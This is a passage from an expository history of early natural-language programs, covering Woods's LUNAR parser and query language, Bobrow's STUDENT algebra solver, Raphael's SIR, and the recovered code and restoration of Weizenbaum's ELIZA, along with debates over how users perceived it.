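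*Transition Network Grammars for Natural Language Analysis* (Woods, 1970) starts from a simpler device, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with a type of word, such as "verb", and the parser may follow it if the next word is of that type. A sentence is grammatical if its words lead from the starting state to a permitted finishing state.

Woods also allowed an arrow to carry the name of a whole phrase. When the parser reaches an arrow marked "noun phrase", it pauses the sentence diagram, works through a separate diagram for noun phrases, and then resumes the sentence diagram with the result. If the noun phrase contains a clause, the parser starts the sentence diagram again for that clause. At this stage the network can handle exactly what a context-free grammar can.

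The "augmented" part is a memory. The parser has a set of labelled stores, called registers, and an arrow can carry instructions to put something into a register, or a condition that looks at what is already there. It can record that the subject is plural, for example, and check the verb when it gets to it, so nobody has to write the rule twice. Woods's specimen sentence was "Does John like Mary?":

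| Word | What the parser does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Does | Finds an auxiliary verb at the start | Type: question. Auxiliary: does |
| John | Runs the noun-phrase diagram | Subject: John |
| like | Finds a verb | Verb: like |
| Mary | Runs the noun-phrase diagram again | Verb phrase: like Mary |
| (end) | Puts the pieces together | Question, John, does, like Mary |

After "like", the parser is in a state where a sentence may end, but a word remains, so it must continue. In general, it must be able to try every possible path, because many English sentences have more than one structure.

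"John does like Mary" takes a different path through the first states because it begins with a noun phrase, and the parser records a statement. The two paths then join, and the final structures differ only in the label "statement" or "question". The program that interprets the result therefore needs only one rule for who likes whom. Linguists of the time got the same effect by deriving both sentences from a shared underlying structure, but parsers that tried to run those derivations backwards were slow or incomplete.

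Melvin Conway had described a similar network for programming languages in 1963, and two groups had since built English parsers on the same principle. Woods's version separated the grammar from the program that ran it, so a person could extend the grammar without knowing how the parser worked. He found that about 50 states and 200 arrows covered quite a diverse range of English.

### Queries that run as programs

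LUNAR's second stage translated the parsed question into a formal language in which each expression was also a small program. A request for the samples that contain silicon became:

*(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))*

The slash introduces the class to go through, here the list of samples. The colon introduces a condition that members must meet, and the semicolon introduces what to do with those that meet it. The computer takes the samples one at a time, tests each for silicon, and prints the names of those that contain it.

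"Every" is a quantifier, a word that specifies how many members of a class a statement is about. In the usual notation of logic, quantifiers change the shape of the whole formula. "Every man is mortal" becomes "for every *x*, if *x* is a man, then *x* is mortal", but "some man is mortal" becomes "for some *x*, *x* is a man and *x* is mortal". In Woods's notation the two formulas differ only in the words EVERY and SOME, so the program can translate the quantifier without changing the rest. The same slot could hold "the", which made the program check that there was exactly one such thing and report an error if there wasn't. It could also hold a number. For "at least three", the program counted the items that met the condition and stopped at the third. BASEBALL had needed a special sequence of searches for each question of this kind.

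LUNAR mostly answered questions by inspecting its stored data. To find out whether every sample contained silicon, it checked each sample in turn. It could not normally deduce the answer from a general fact, such as that every sample contains some amount of every element, though Woods had designed the notation so that a theorem-proving program could use it too. Inspection was quick and adequate for a table of rocks, but it cannot prove anything about an infinite class.

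### A question about plagioclase

Woods gave a full account of how LUNAR interpreted this question:

*What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?*

Plagioclase is a common rock-forming mineral, and its modal concentration is its share of the rock as a whole. Rubidium is a metallic element.

The parser produced a structure in which the subject was "the average of" certain concentrations. It also worked out that "that" stands for the samples, so the clause at the end says that the samples contain rubidium. The interpreter then began at the top and worked inwards, choosing its rules by the main word of each phrase:

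1. The verb "is" with "what" calls for printing the value of the subject.
2. "The" calls for a single value.
3. "Average" calls for a set of measurements to average.
4. "Concentration", with "modal" in front of it, calls for lines of the chemical table that give the amount of a mineral in a whole sample. The rule for ordinary concentrations does not apply, because it excludes phrases with "modal". If the question had mentioned no samples, this rule would have assumed all of them.
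5. "Samples that contain rubidium" calls for going through the list of samples and keeping those that pass the test for RB, the database's code for rubidium. The dictionary also supplies PLAG for plagioclase.

The interpreter then had to combine the pieces in the right order. In LUNAR, "samples" with no "the" or "some" before it normally meant "every sample". If that quantifier governed the whole query, the program would print a separate average for each sample. But the rule for "average" required a set, so the interpreter turned "for every sample" into an instruction to pool the measurements from all the samples. The final query was to collect every whole-rock plagioclase measurement from every sample that contains rubidium, average them, and print the result.

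Suppose, with invented figures, that only two samples contain rubidium. One has plagioclase measurements of 20 and 22 per cent, and the other has a single measurement of 30. LUNAR's query gives 24, the average of the three measurements. With the quantifier in the wrong place, it would give a separate average for each sample, 21 and 30. A geologist might also want the average of those two averages, 25.5, and the English wording allows that reading too.

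### Patches in the grammar

Questions about Moon rocks raised the same problem as the pyramid, the block and the box. In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the last four words could grammatically go with "give", "analysis" or "breccias" (rocks made of broken fragments). People know they go with "analysis", because one analyses a rock for elements. Winograd's SHRDLU, a blocks program from the same years, could settle such a question by checking its simulated table. Woods wrote a facility for LUNAR's parser that collected all the phrases a modifier could belong to and determined which made most sense.

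The version that LUNAR's team demonstrated, however, took a shortcut by attaching the modifier to the nearest phrase that could take its preposition. Each interpretation rule therefore had to check several places for a piece that might have been attached to the wrong phrase. To handle "the average concentration of silicon over the breccias", the team let "over" modify "concentration", so LUNAR would also have accepted "the concentration of silicon over S10046", which isn't English. Woods presented this as an example of the wrong way to attack a problem.

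A user asking about rocks would rarely type the bad phrase, so the looseness did little harm in LUNAR. But Woods expected it to cause trouble as a grammar grew, because the parser would find more and more false structures in good sentences. A program's success on one narrow subject could therefore depend on shortcuts that would fail on a wider one, even if much of its machinery was general, as LUNAR's was.

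### Questions from the geologists

In January 1971, six months after the project began, Woods and his colleagues demonstrated a preliminary version at the Second Annual Lunar Science Conference, where lunar scientists asked it questions. Nobody told them how to phrase their requests, and the team typed each one in exactly as asked. LUNAR understood and answered 78 per cent correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in coding the dictionary, and 10 per cent because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. The often-quoted figure of 90 per cent counts the clerical failures as successes, so it may be a fair estimate of what the method could do after some correction, but it overstates LUNAR's performance at the conference.

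Woods's 1978 account gives these percentages without the number of questions, so readers cannot tell how much luck could have affected them. The questions also had to be about what was in the database, and the team excluded comparisons because LUNAR could not yet handle them. A later version could find the breccias that averaged more than 6 per cent titanium, but in January 1971 the team would not have counted such a question, even though a geologist might naturally ask it.

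The people who questioned LUNAR were specialists who knew which minerals occur in which rocks and what kinds of measurements a laboratory makes, so they were unlikely to ask senseless questions and could spot an absurd answer. They also did not have to complete any research with the system. Esfahany, in *April 4, 1973*, a summary of a *Computerworld* article, describes LUNAR as a tool that geologists used to study the Moon samples, but Woods wrote that it was "never fully put to the test of real operational use".

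Even so, this was far more evidence than most such programs had. Stanley Petrick, who worked on parsing at IBM, said in 1976 that LUNAR was the only question-answering system anyone had tried to evaluate against the needs of its intended users (quoted in Tennant, *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, 1980). Tennant looked through 42 papers on language processing from a leading 1977 conference and found that only four attempted any evaluation beyond a few examples of success.

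He showed how little such examples prove with twelve requests to PLANES, a later system that answered questions about aircraft records. Five worked and seven failed, and he invited his readers to guess which. "What types of aircraft are there" worked, but "What planes do you know about" did not.

Tennant proposed giving a set of problems to people who knew the subject but not the system's limits, and recording everything they typed. This would measure how well the system did the job its designers intended. To find out whether the designers had chosen the right job, he proposed having a researcher answer in place of the program, telling the users so, and comparing their requests with what the program could handle.

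In *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers*, Tennant (1979) tested two systems and found that they covered too little of what their users needed and expected to ask about. LUNAR's percentages could not measure this gap, because the team had restricted the questions to what the database held.

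## STUDENT, a program that solved algebra problems written in English

STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote for his doctorate at MIT, solved school algebra problems typed in English. It turned the sentences into equations, solved them and printed the answer as a sentence. It took most of its facts from the problem itself, whereas BASEBALL and LUNAR looked up their answers in stored data.

Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, chose algebra partly because equations, which programmers already knew how to solve, are a good way to store the content of algebra problems. High school textbooks also offered plenty of problems in fairly manageable English, and he could compare the program's speed with a person's. STUDENT could represent only numbers, with or without a unit such as dollars, so it had to treat fish, soldiers and uncles as numbers. The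 only relation it could represent between them was equality.

### Tom's customers

In the best-known problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of his advertisements. He runs 45 advertisements, and the question is how many customers he gets. This table shows the wording in pieces, first as typed and then after each of STUDENT's first two steps:

| As typed | After substitution | After tagging |
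|---|---|---|
| If the number of customers Tom gets | (no change) | If the number of/0 customers Tom gets/verb |
| is twice the square of 20 per cent of | is 2 times the square 20 percent of | is 2 times/1 the square/1 20 percent/2 of/0 |
| the number of advertisements he runs, | (no change) | the number of/0 advertisements he/pronoun runs, |
| and the number of advertisements he runs is 45, | (no change) | and the number of/0 advertisements he/pronoun runs is 45, |
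| what is the number of customers Tom gets? | (no change) | what/question is the number of/0 customers Tom gets/verb? |

STUDENT always made the substitutions in the second column. "Twice", for example, always means "2 times" in an algebra problem. The program then looked up each word in its dictionary and tagged some of them. A number marks an operator, a word that may call for arithmetic, and its size determines how early the program deals with the word. "Runs" has no tag, although it is a verb. This did no harm, because "is" supplies the equality here.

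Next, STUDENT split the problem into what Bobrow called kernel sentences, which are simple enough to turn directly into equations. It did this by matching patterns. One pattern is "if", followed by any words, a comma, a question word and any more words. It separates the statement from the question. Another pattern looks for a comma followed by "and", and cuts the statement in two there. That leaves three sentences:

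- the number of/0 customers Tom gets/verb is 2 times/1 the square/1 20 percent/2 of/0 the number of/0 advertisements he/pronoun runs
- the number of/0 advertisements he/pronoun runs is 45
- what/question is the number of/0 customers Tom gets/verb

In the first sentence, the program set the phrases on either side of "is" equal to each other. It then searched each phrase from left to right for an operator of level 2, then level 1, then level 0. It acted on the first one it found and started again on what remained. The right-hand phrase changes as follows, with *A* short for "the number of advertisements he runs":

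| Operator | What STUDENT does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 2 times the square 20 percent of *A* |
| percent | Divides the number before it by 100 | 2 times the square 0.2 of *A* |
| times | Multiplies the two sides | 2 × (the square 0.2 of *A*) |
| square | Squares everything after it | 2 × (0.2 of *A*)² |
| of | Multiplies, because a number comes before it | 2 × (0.2 × *A*)² |

The "of" inside *A* has no number before it, so the program left it alone as part of a name.

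The levels also settle an ambiguity. The English could mean squaring the 20 per cent first and then multiplying by the number of advertisements, which would give Tom 3.6 customers. STUDENT never produced this reading, and needed no information about customers coming in whole numbers to avoid it, because "square" has a higher level than "of" and therefore applies to everything after it.

For the question, STUDENT created a new unknown, X00001, and set it equal to the quantity the user wanted. It now had three equations:

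- X00001 = number of customers Tom gets
- number of advertisements he runs = 45
- number of customers Tom gets = 2 × (0.2 × number of advertisements he runs)²

Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162. The program printed that the number of customers Tom gets is 162.

### Guppies and ages

Many problems express an equality without "is". STUDENT matched "Mary has 3 guppies" to a pattern of any words, a verb, a number and then any words. It treated the sentence as "The number of guppies Mary has is 3". The same pattern works for "The witches of Firth brew 3 magic potions" if the dictionary lists "brew" as a verb.

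Problems about ages needed special rules, because people write "Bill's father" when they mean the father's age. STUDENT inserted the missing word "age" after the names of people. It also had a rule for a well-known puzzle in which Mary is twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now. Mary is 24, and the solver has to find Ann's age. STUDENT replaced "was when" with "was *K* years ago. *K* years ago", which breaks the sentence into two facts:

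- Mary's age = 2 × (Ann's age − *K*)
- Mary's age − *K* = Ann's age

Ann is 18, and *K* is 6. The program solved the problem in under a minute, while a graduate student took more than five minutes. But Bobrow reported that the student set up the equations much faster after learning the trick with *K*, so the comparison mostly shows how useful the trick was.

### When the equations run out

Some problems leave out facts that any reader would supply. In one, a span is 9 inches, a fathom is 6 feet, and the task is to find how many spans make a fathom. STUDENT's first equations had no solution because none of them related feet to inches. The program then searched a store of general facts, found that a foot is 12 inches, and answered that 1 fathom is 8 spans.

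Another problem gives the distance from Boston to New York as 250 miles and a car's gas consumption as 15 miles per gallon, and asks how much gas the trip uses. STUDENT searched its store of facts using the first word of each quantity's name, ignoring "number of" at the beginning. Under "distance" it found that distance equals speed times time and also equals gas consumption times the number of gallons used. Only the second equation helped, and it did not mention Boston. The program therefore assumed that "distance" meant "distance between Boston and New York", because the shorter name appears whole inside the longer one. It made similar assumptions about the gas, printed all of them for the user, and gave the answer as 16.66 gallons.

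With this method, STUDENT could use each stored fact only once per problem, because "distance" could stand for only one distance. It could not solve a problem about two trains if it had to apply "distance equals speed times time" to each train.

STUDENT also had a list of optional substitutions, which it tried only after failing to solve a problem without them. In a problem that compares the perimeters of a rectangle and a triangle, the program could treat "perimeter of the rectangle" as the name of a single quantity. Another problem gives half the perimeter and asks for the length and width, so the program had to replace "perimeter" with twice the sum of the length and width.

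As a last resort, STUDENT asked the user for help. It could not work out the weight of a ship's cargo from a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000. The user typed that the cargo was the difference between the two, and STUDENT answered 5,000 tons. Help was not always enough. In another problem, there were 7 apples on a table, and the square of the difference between the numbers of apples and oranges was 9. The answer is 4 or 10 oranges, but STUDENT gave up because it could not solve quadratic equations.

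### Two names for one number

STUDENT identified a quantity only by the words of its name, so it could mistake one quantity for two. Bobrow gave the example of "students who passed the admissions test" and "successful candidates", which may well be the same people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the students who passed the test are 10 per cent of a school, that there are 30 successful candidates, and that the question is how many students the school has. STUDENT would write:

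- number of students who passed the admissions test = 0.1 × number of students in the school
- number of successful candidates = 30
- X00001 = number of students in the school

A reader sees at once that the school has 300 students, but STUDENT has three equations with four unknowns and nothing to connect the 30 with the 10 per cent. Its rule about shorter names does not help, because neither phrase contains the other. Another rule lets a pronoun stand for any string of words, but there is no pronoun here. Bobrow wrote that the program would never match these phrases by itself, since it had no information about the real world and "its value system for success".

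A user could solve this by telling STUDENT that "successful candidates" sometimes means "students who passed the admissions test". But that covers only one pair of phrases, and if "those admitted" appeared in the next problem, somebody would have to add that too.

The patterns caused other mistakes. STUDENT split "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears" at the "and", which left "4 pears" as a separate sentence. It treated "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow thought minor changes could correct some errors of this kind, but others would require a much better grammar and parser. The program already filled almost all of the computer's memory.

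He also admitted that STUDENT could not solve most textbook story problems as written, though he could usually find a paraphrase that it could solve. This is a serious qualification, because someone who rewords a problem so that each quantity keeps the same name throughout has already done some of the hardest work of understanding it.

### Did STUDENT understand English?

Bobrow said that a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and "answers questions based on information contained in the input". STUDENT plainly met this definition, but it is very easy to meet, because the subset is whatever the program accepts and a sentence it rejects doesn't count against it. The 1960 program that only compared a question with stored sentences would also pass.

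Bobrow also proposed measuring how far a program's understanding went by the grammar it allowed, the relations it could represent and the deductions it could make. STUDENT does best on deduction. It derived the number 162, which appears nowhere in the problem about Tom, by a method that works for any figures. An observer can also check its equations as well as its final answer. It does worst on relations, since it could represent only equality between numbers.

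Marvin Minsky, who supervised the thesis, was more enthusiastic. In 1968 he called STUDENT an outstanding example of "the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems", a remark that opens Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *STUDENT*. His description is fair for words like "twice" and "percent", which the program turned into the right arithmetic. Minsky also had a point about the optional substitutions, because STUDENT changed its reading of "perimeter" when the first reading didn't produce a solution. But the program had no meaning at all for "customers" or "advertisements", and would have given the same answer if the problem had used other nouns in their place.

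### Fingers, hands and John

*SIR* (Raphael, 1964), another MIT thesis that Minsky supervised, addressed this missing part. Its program, the Semantic Information Retriever, stored relations between the things that words name, such as class membership, part and whole, ownership and left-to-right position. Raphael entered the facts that every boy is a person, that a finger is part of a hand and that each person has two hands. When he asked how many fingers John has, SIR replied that it didn't know whether a finger was part of John. After Raphael added that John is a boy, SIR requested the number of fingers per hand, and when he entered five, it answered 10. Although no sentence he had entered mentioned both John and hands, the program had followed the links from John to boy, from boy to person, and from person to hand and finger, and multiplied two by five.

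Raphael also expected more of a machine that understands than Bobrow did. He thought it had to recognise what its facts implied and pick out those relevant to a question, and that stored English sentences were a poor basis for this. Once SIR learned that John was a boy, it could apply facts about persons to him, whereas STUDENT treated two differently worded phrases as unrelated until a rule or a user connected them. But SIR accepted only about twenty sentence patterns, and it too sometimes needed a cooperative user. It rejected "Each person has two hands" as ambiguous, because "has" can refer to parts or to property, and Raphael had to rephrase the sentence.

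## ELIZA and what its recovered code shows

In 1952 Christopher Strachey wrote a program that composed love letters on the Ferranti Mark 1, the commercial successor to the Manchester machine that Turing had described. Each sentence was either "You are my" followed by an adjective and a noun, or "My (noun) (verb) your (noun)" with some adjectives and adverbs added. The program picked the words at random from lists of endearments and signed each letter "M.U.C.", for Manchester University Computer. The letters were fluent, if gushing, but the program took no input from the recipient.

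ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966, also filled gaps in ready-made sentences, many of them with the user's own words. The user typed a remark on a typewriter connected to a shared computer and got a reply in capitals. In its best-known role, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, whose followers mostly reflect patients' statements back to them.

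### One reply, step by step

ELIZA took its English from the user and from a script, a separate file of keywords and reply patterns that gives the program its role. The therapist's script, DOCTOR, appears in full in Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966). This is its rule for the word "my":

| Part of the rule | What it means |
|---|---|
| MY = YOUR | Replace "my" with "your" |
| 2 | The keyword's rank |
| 0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0 | First pattern: "your", then a family word such as "mother", with any words before, between and after |
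| TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY | First reply for this pattern |
| WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5 | Second reply, where 5 is whatever followed the family word |
| YOUR 4 | Third reply, where 4 is the family word |
| WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR 4 | Fourth reply |
| 0 YOUR 0 | Second pattern: anything that contains "your" |
| YOUR 3 | First reply for this pattern, where 3 is everything after "your" |
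| WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR 3 | Second reply |
| DOES THAT SUGGEST ANYTHING ELSE WHICH BELONGS TO YOU | Third reply, with no gap to fill |
| IS IT IMPORTANT TO YOU THAT 2 3 | Fourth reply, where 2 is "your" |

Early in the conversation that opens Weizenbaum's paper, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA processes the sentence like this:

1. It scans from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. It has found none by the time it reaches the comma, so it discards "Well".
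2. It finds the keyword "my" and replaces it with "your". It also replaces "me" with "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It tries the first pattern, which fails because the script does not list "boyfriend" as a family word.
4. It tries the second pattern, which splits the text into an empty part, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
5. It fills the first reply for that pattern and prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

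Many sentences contain several keywords, and ELIZA uses the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me." If ELIZA used "I" because it comes first, it might reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" very often have a specific person in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and ELIZA could ask who in particular. The highest rank in DOCTOR is 50, for "computer" and "machine". If a user mentions computers, ELIZA is likely to ask whether computers worry them, whatever else is in the phrase.

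Each time a pattern matches, ELIZA uses the next reply in that pattern's list, so it does not repeat a reply until it has used them all. The published conversation matches the family pattern four times, and the four replies appear in the order of the table. "My mother takes care of me" happened to come second, so ELIZA replied "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU", which sounds attentive. If the user had typed "My mother died when I was six" at that point, the same rule would have produced "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY DIED WHEN YOU WAS SIX".

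When ELIZA finds no keyword, it usually gives a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON", but it can also use a saved reply. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, ELIZA prepares an extra reply from that sentence and adds it to a queue. In the published conversation, the user's last input is the single word "Bullies." ELIZA has no rule for this word, so it uses the oldest reply in the queue, a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The reply reads as if a therapist had connected the bullies with the boyfriend, but any other input without a keyword would have produced the same question.

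Weizenbaum compared this process to a foreigner who knows little English, catches only the words "I am" in a sentence, and politely asks "How long have you been" followed by the rest. This method works whatever the rest means, so ELIZA meets only the least demanding standard of understanding, which is to give a fitting reply. DOCTOR doesn't build formal queries, draw conclusions or carry out orders. STUDENT, Bobrow's algebra program, also matched patterns of words, but it turned them into equations that somebody could check.

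The role of therapist hid ELIZA's lack of knowledge well. Weizenbaum pointed out that if someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The programmer could therefore leave out all knowledge of the world. BASEBALL and LUNAR needed databases, but ELIZA's largest dictionary at the time of Weizenbaum's paper had about 50 keywords.

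### The printout in the MIT archives

Weizenbaum published DOCTOR but not ELIZA, the program that ran it, and for more than fifty years other programmers knew ELIZA only from his description and from imitations. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular imitation in the 1970s, went through a box of Weizenbaum's papers on a video call with the MIT archivist Myles Crowley. They found a printout of the program in the first folder. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) gives its length as 411 lines. The printout contains the complete main program but lacks some of the functions it relies on, although the library's record for Weizenbaum's *Computer conversations, 1965* calls it a complete listing.

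The printout showed that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, which combined MAD, a general-purpose programming language, with SLIP, a set of list-processing functions he had designed for adding to such languages. He disliked the idea that programmers should have to learn a new language just to process lists. Many people had believed that he wrote ELIZA in Lisp, the usual language of AI research. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) traces the mistake to a Lisp version that Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote soon after the 1966 paper. Cosell's version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while the original stayed on a computer that was not connected to the network.

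Marino and Berry distinguish at least five versions of ELIZA between 1965 and 1968, and the printout is the second. It lacks some features of the 1966 paper, including the command that lets a rule give up on one keyword and try the next, but it also has features that the paper leaves out. According to the paper, only a comma or a full stop ends a phrase, whereas in the code the word "but" also ends one. This explains one of ELIZA's replies in the published conversation. The user calls ELIZA "not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice that", and ELIZA asks "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE". Under the rules in the paper, the question would have continued "BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT".

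The biggest surprise in the recovered code was that users could rewrite the script without leaving the conversation. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this. A plus sign switches ELIZA to a teaching mode with commands for adding, replacing and ranking rules, and an asterisk adds a single rule. They used the asterisk to add a rule that answers "hi" with "hello from" plus whatever came next. When they then typed "hi there you fun program you", ELIZA printed "HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I".

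They also changed "hello from" to "goodbye" and typed "hi to all my friends". ELIZA answered "YOUR FRIENDS", because "my" outranked the new keyword, "hi". After they gave "hi" a rank of 9, the same greeting produced "GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS".

Weizenbaum hinted at this feature when he wrote that he named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess, because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. But the only editing method he described in the paper was a separate text editor. Lane and colleagues think he abandoned the built-in editor because separate ones were available. The built-in editor made scripts easier to write, but it did not let ELIZA learn in Turing's sense, because a person still had to work out each new rule and type it in.

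### Running it again

Lane and colleagues ran the recovered program on software that emulates the IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum used, together with a restored copy of MIT's time-sharing system. They typed in most of the old listing by hand, wrote replacements for missing functions and found a single wrong character that made the program crash. ELIZA held a conversation again on 21 December 2024. By their count, 96 per cent of the running code matches the printouts exactly.

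The researchers gave the recovered ELIZA the DOCTOR script from the 1966 paper because they had no sample conversations for the simpler scripts attached to the printout. It reproduced the published conversation except in two places. It could not handle "I'm", so they typed "I am" instead. When the user said that ELIZA was like her father, it printed "= DIT", a cross-reference to another rule, instead of asking what resemblance she saw. The published conversation therefore probably came from a different version. They also found that ELIZA crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", a bug that nobody had noticed by reading the code.

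The restoration is good evidence that Weizenbaum did not make up ELIZA's side of the conversation, since an early version of the program produces nearly all of it. The user's lines, however, differ between versions. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the published text with an archived transcript dated 22 March 1965. In the transcript, after ELIZA says it is sorry to hear that she is depressed, the user answers "He's right. I am unhappy", and then hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper she answers "It's true. I am unhappy", and later hopes to get along with her mother, who does not appear in the archived transcript. Another early printed version has "that much is clear" where the paper has "that much seems certain".

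Marino and Berry also found handwritten edits on copies of the conversation, and a second, duller conversation that Weizenbaum had submitted with the paper. They think he used the transcript to adjust the program until the dialogue was more resonant, but they do not accuse him of inventing the famous conversation. Berry and Ciston think it likely that he drew on several conversations. Either way, the published text is a polished demonstration of what the rules could do with suitable input, and is poor evidence of how an unhappy person talked to a computer in 1965.

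### Scripts for teaching

Weizenbaum complained in 1967 that the original ELIZA "can do very little other than generate plausible responses". His next version could evaluate mathematical expressions, store the results and hold three scripts at once. Berry (2024) lists the scripts that he and his colleagues have recovered or found traces of:

- ARITHM does calculations during the conversation and reports the results.
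- FIGURE deals with mathematical definitions.
- NEWENG discusses the New England states.
- ELEVTR and POLETA, which survive only as printed output, discuss the physics of an elevator and a paradox in relativity.
- SPACKS, also known only from its output, discusses a line by the poet Barry Spacks, who taught at MIT.

An undergraduate wrote another that parodied President Nixon. Scripts also existed in Welsh and German by the time of the 1966 paper.

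*Inventing ELIZA* (2026), a book by Ciston, Berry and six colleagues, including Shrager and Marino, presents the code and several of these scripts. Before it was published, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) summarised its argument that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform that people have wrongly reduced to the therapist. They are right that ELIZA and DOCTOR differ, and that ARITHM did sums a user could check, which DOCTOR could not do. But most of the sophistication belongs to the versions from 1967 onward, whose source code is lost. The only recovered program is an early one with fewer features than Weizenbaum described in 1966.

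Marino and colleagues discuss some of the same material in "Conversations about conversational code", a 2026 article in the journal *AI & Society*. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), the article grew out of four years they spent reading the code together. It covers the undocumented features, the edited conversations and the program's unnamed users.

### What Weizenbaum wanted to find out

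Shrager argues that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA to be a chatbot and built it to study how people interpret what a machine tells them. There is decent evidence for this. In 1962 Weizenbaum published a short article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. He joked in it that an AI programmer's success could be measured by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. The full title of the ELIZA paper describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. An unpublished outline in the archive proposes experiments on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

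Weizenbaum suggested similar experiments in the 1966 paper. One was to let people believe that a human was typing the replies from another room, then make ELIZA gradually worse and see when they stopped believing it. But he never ran them, and most of the paper is about how to manipulate text. He also hoped that ELIZA would build a picture of the user's beliefs and detect contradictions in them, which would matter mostly to somebody who wanted a better conversational program. He seems to have wanted both a tool for experiments and a better conversational program, so Shrager's claim that ELIZA "was not intended as a chatbot at all" goes too far.

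In the same discussion Weizenbaum reported that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test", and immediately asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. It needed a better design because his users were instructed to talk as they would to a psychiatrist, whereas Turing's interrogator tries to expose the machine. Weizenbaum also did not report how many people he meant, what they had been told beforehand or how long they talked. Interrogators in the 2025 trials, who knew that one player was a machine, usually spotted ELIZA.

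Gonçalves accuses Weizenbaum of changing the meaning of the Turing test. In his account, Turing had asked whether a machine could learn to converse like a human, and Weizenbaum turned this into a question about how easily a simple machine can mislead people. Gonçalves blames this change for most of the usual criticisms of the test and for the Loebner contests. He notes that a program called PC Therapist won the first three contests.

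Weizenbaum asked a different question from Turing's, and ELIZA learned nothing by itself. He did not present the program as a step toward a thinking machine. He opened the paper by saying that a program's magic "crumbles away" once somebody explains it in plain language, and that few programs needed such an explanation more than ELIZA did. Fooling people had been part of Turing's game from the start, so Weizenbaum did not introduce that idea. PC Therapist's wins show that ELIZA's methods were popular with contestants, but not that a single sentence in Weizenbaum's paper changed how people read Turing.

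The two men's views were also closer than this charge suggests. Gonçalves himself quotes Turing's 1948 report, in which Turing wrote that our own "state of mind and training" matter as much as the thing itself when we judge whether it is intelligent. Turing wrote that one man might call a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out its rules. Weizenbaum made almost the same point in his remark about explaining the magic away.

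### Were users taken in?

The "ELIZA effect" is a later name for people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into a computer's words, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put it in 1995. The usual evidence is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, which Berry and Ciston reprint in two versions. In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he added, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He told much the same story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to show how deeply people became involved with the program, and concluded that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

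That conclusion goes well beyond what the story shows. The secretary did not mistake ELIZA for a person, and people can want privacy without believing that anyone is listening, as they do when writing a diary. Her boss was also standing beside her. The story does show that someone who knew how ELIZA came about could still type things into it that she did not want him to read.

Later writers have often confused the secretary with the "young lady" of the published conversation. Berry and Ciston at first wondered whether either woman existed, or whether Weizenbaum had combined several people. In August 2024 they added that they believed they knew the secretary's name but were still discussing how to acknowledge her.

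Weizenbaum also told the writer Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge were "instant converts" who urged him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. They knew it was a program, so if they were mistaken, it was about what it might do for patients. The people he found hard to convince that ELIZA was a machine are better evidence of deception, but he gave no details about them.

More reliable records come from Massachusetts General Hospital, where the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton and his colleagues Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch used ELIZA to study conversation between two parties. In an exchange they published in 1967, a person reports having been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. The person replies that the feelings usually start on the way to work, and the program asks for a little more detail. Shrager reports that original transcripts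 of their subjects' conversations have turned up in the archive of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, together with the script, called YAPYAP. When researchers ran the script, it reproduced the program's side exactly. So these conversations really took place, and they are a better guide to what people typed than Weizenbaum's polished example. They are not enough by themselves to establish what anyone believed, because a person who keeps answering may be playing along.

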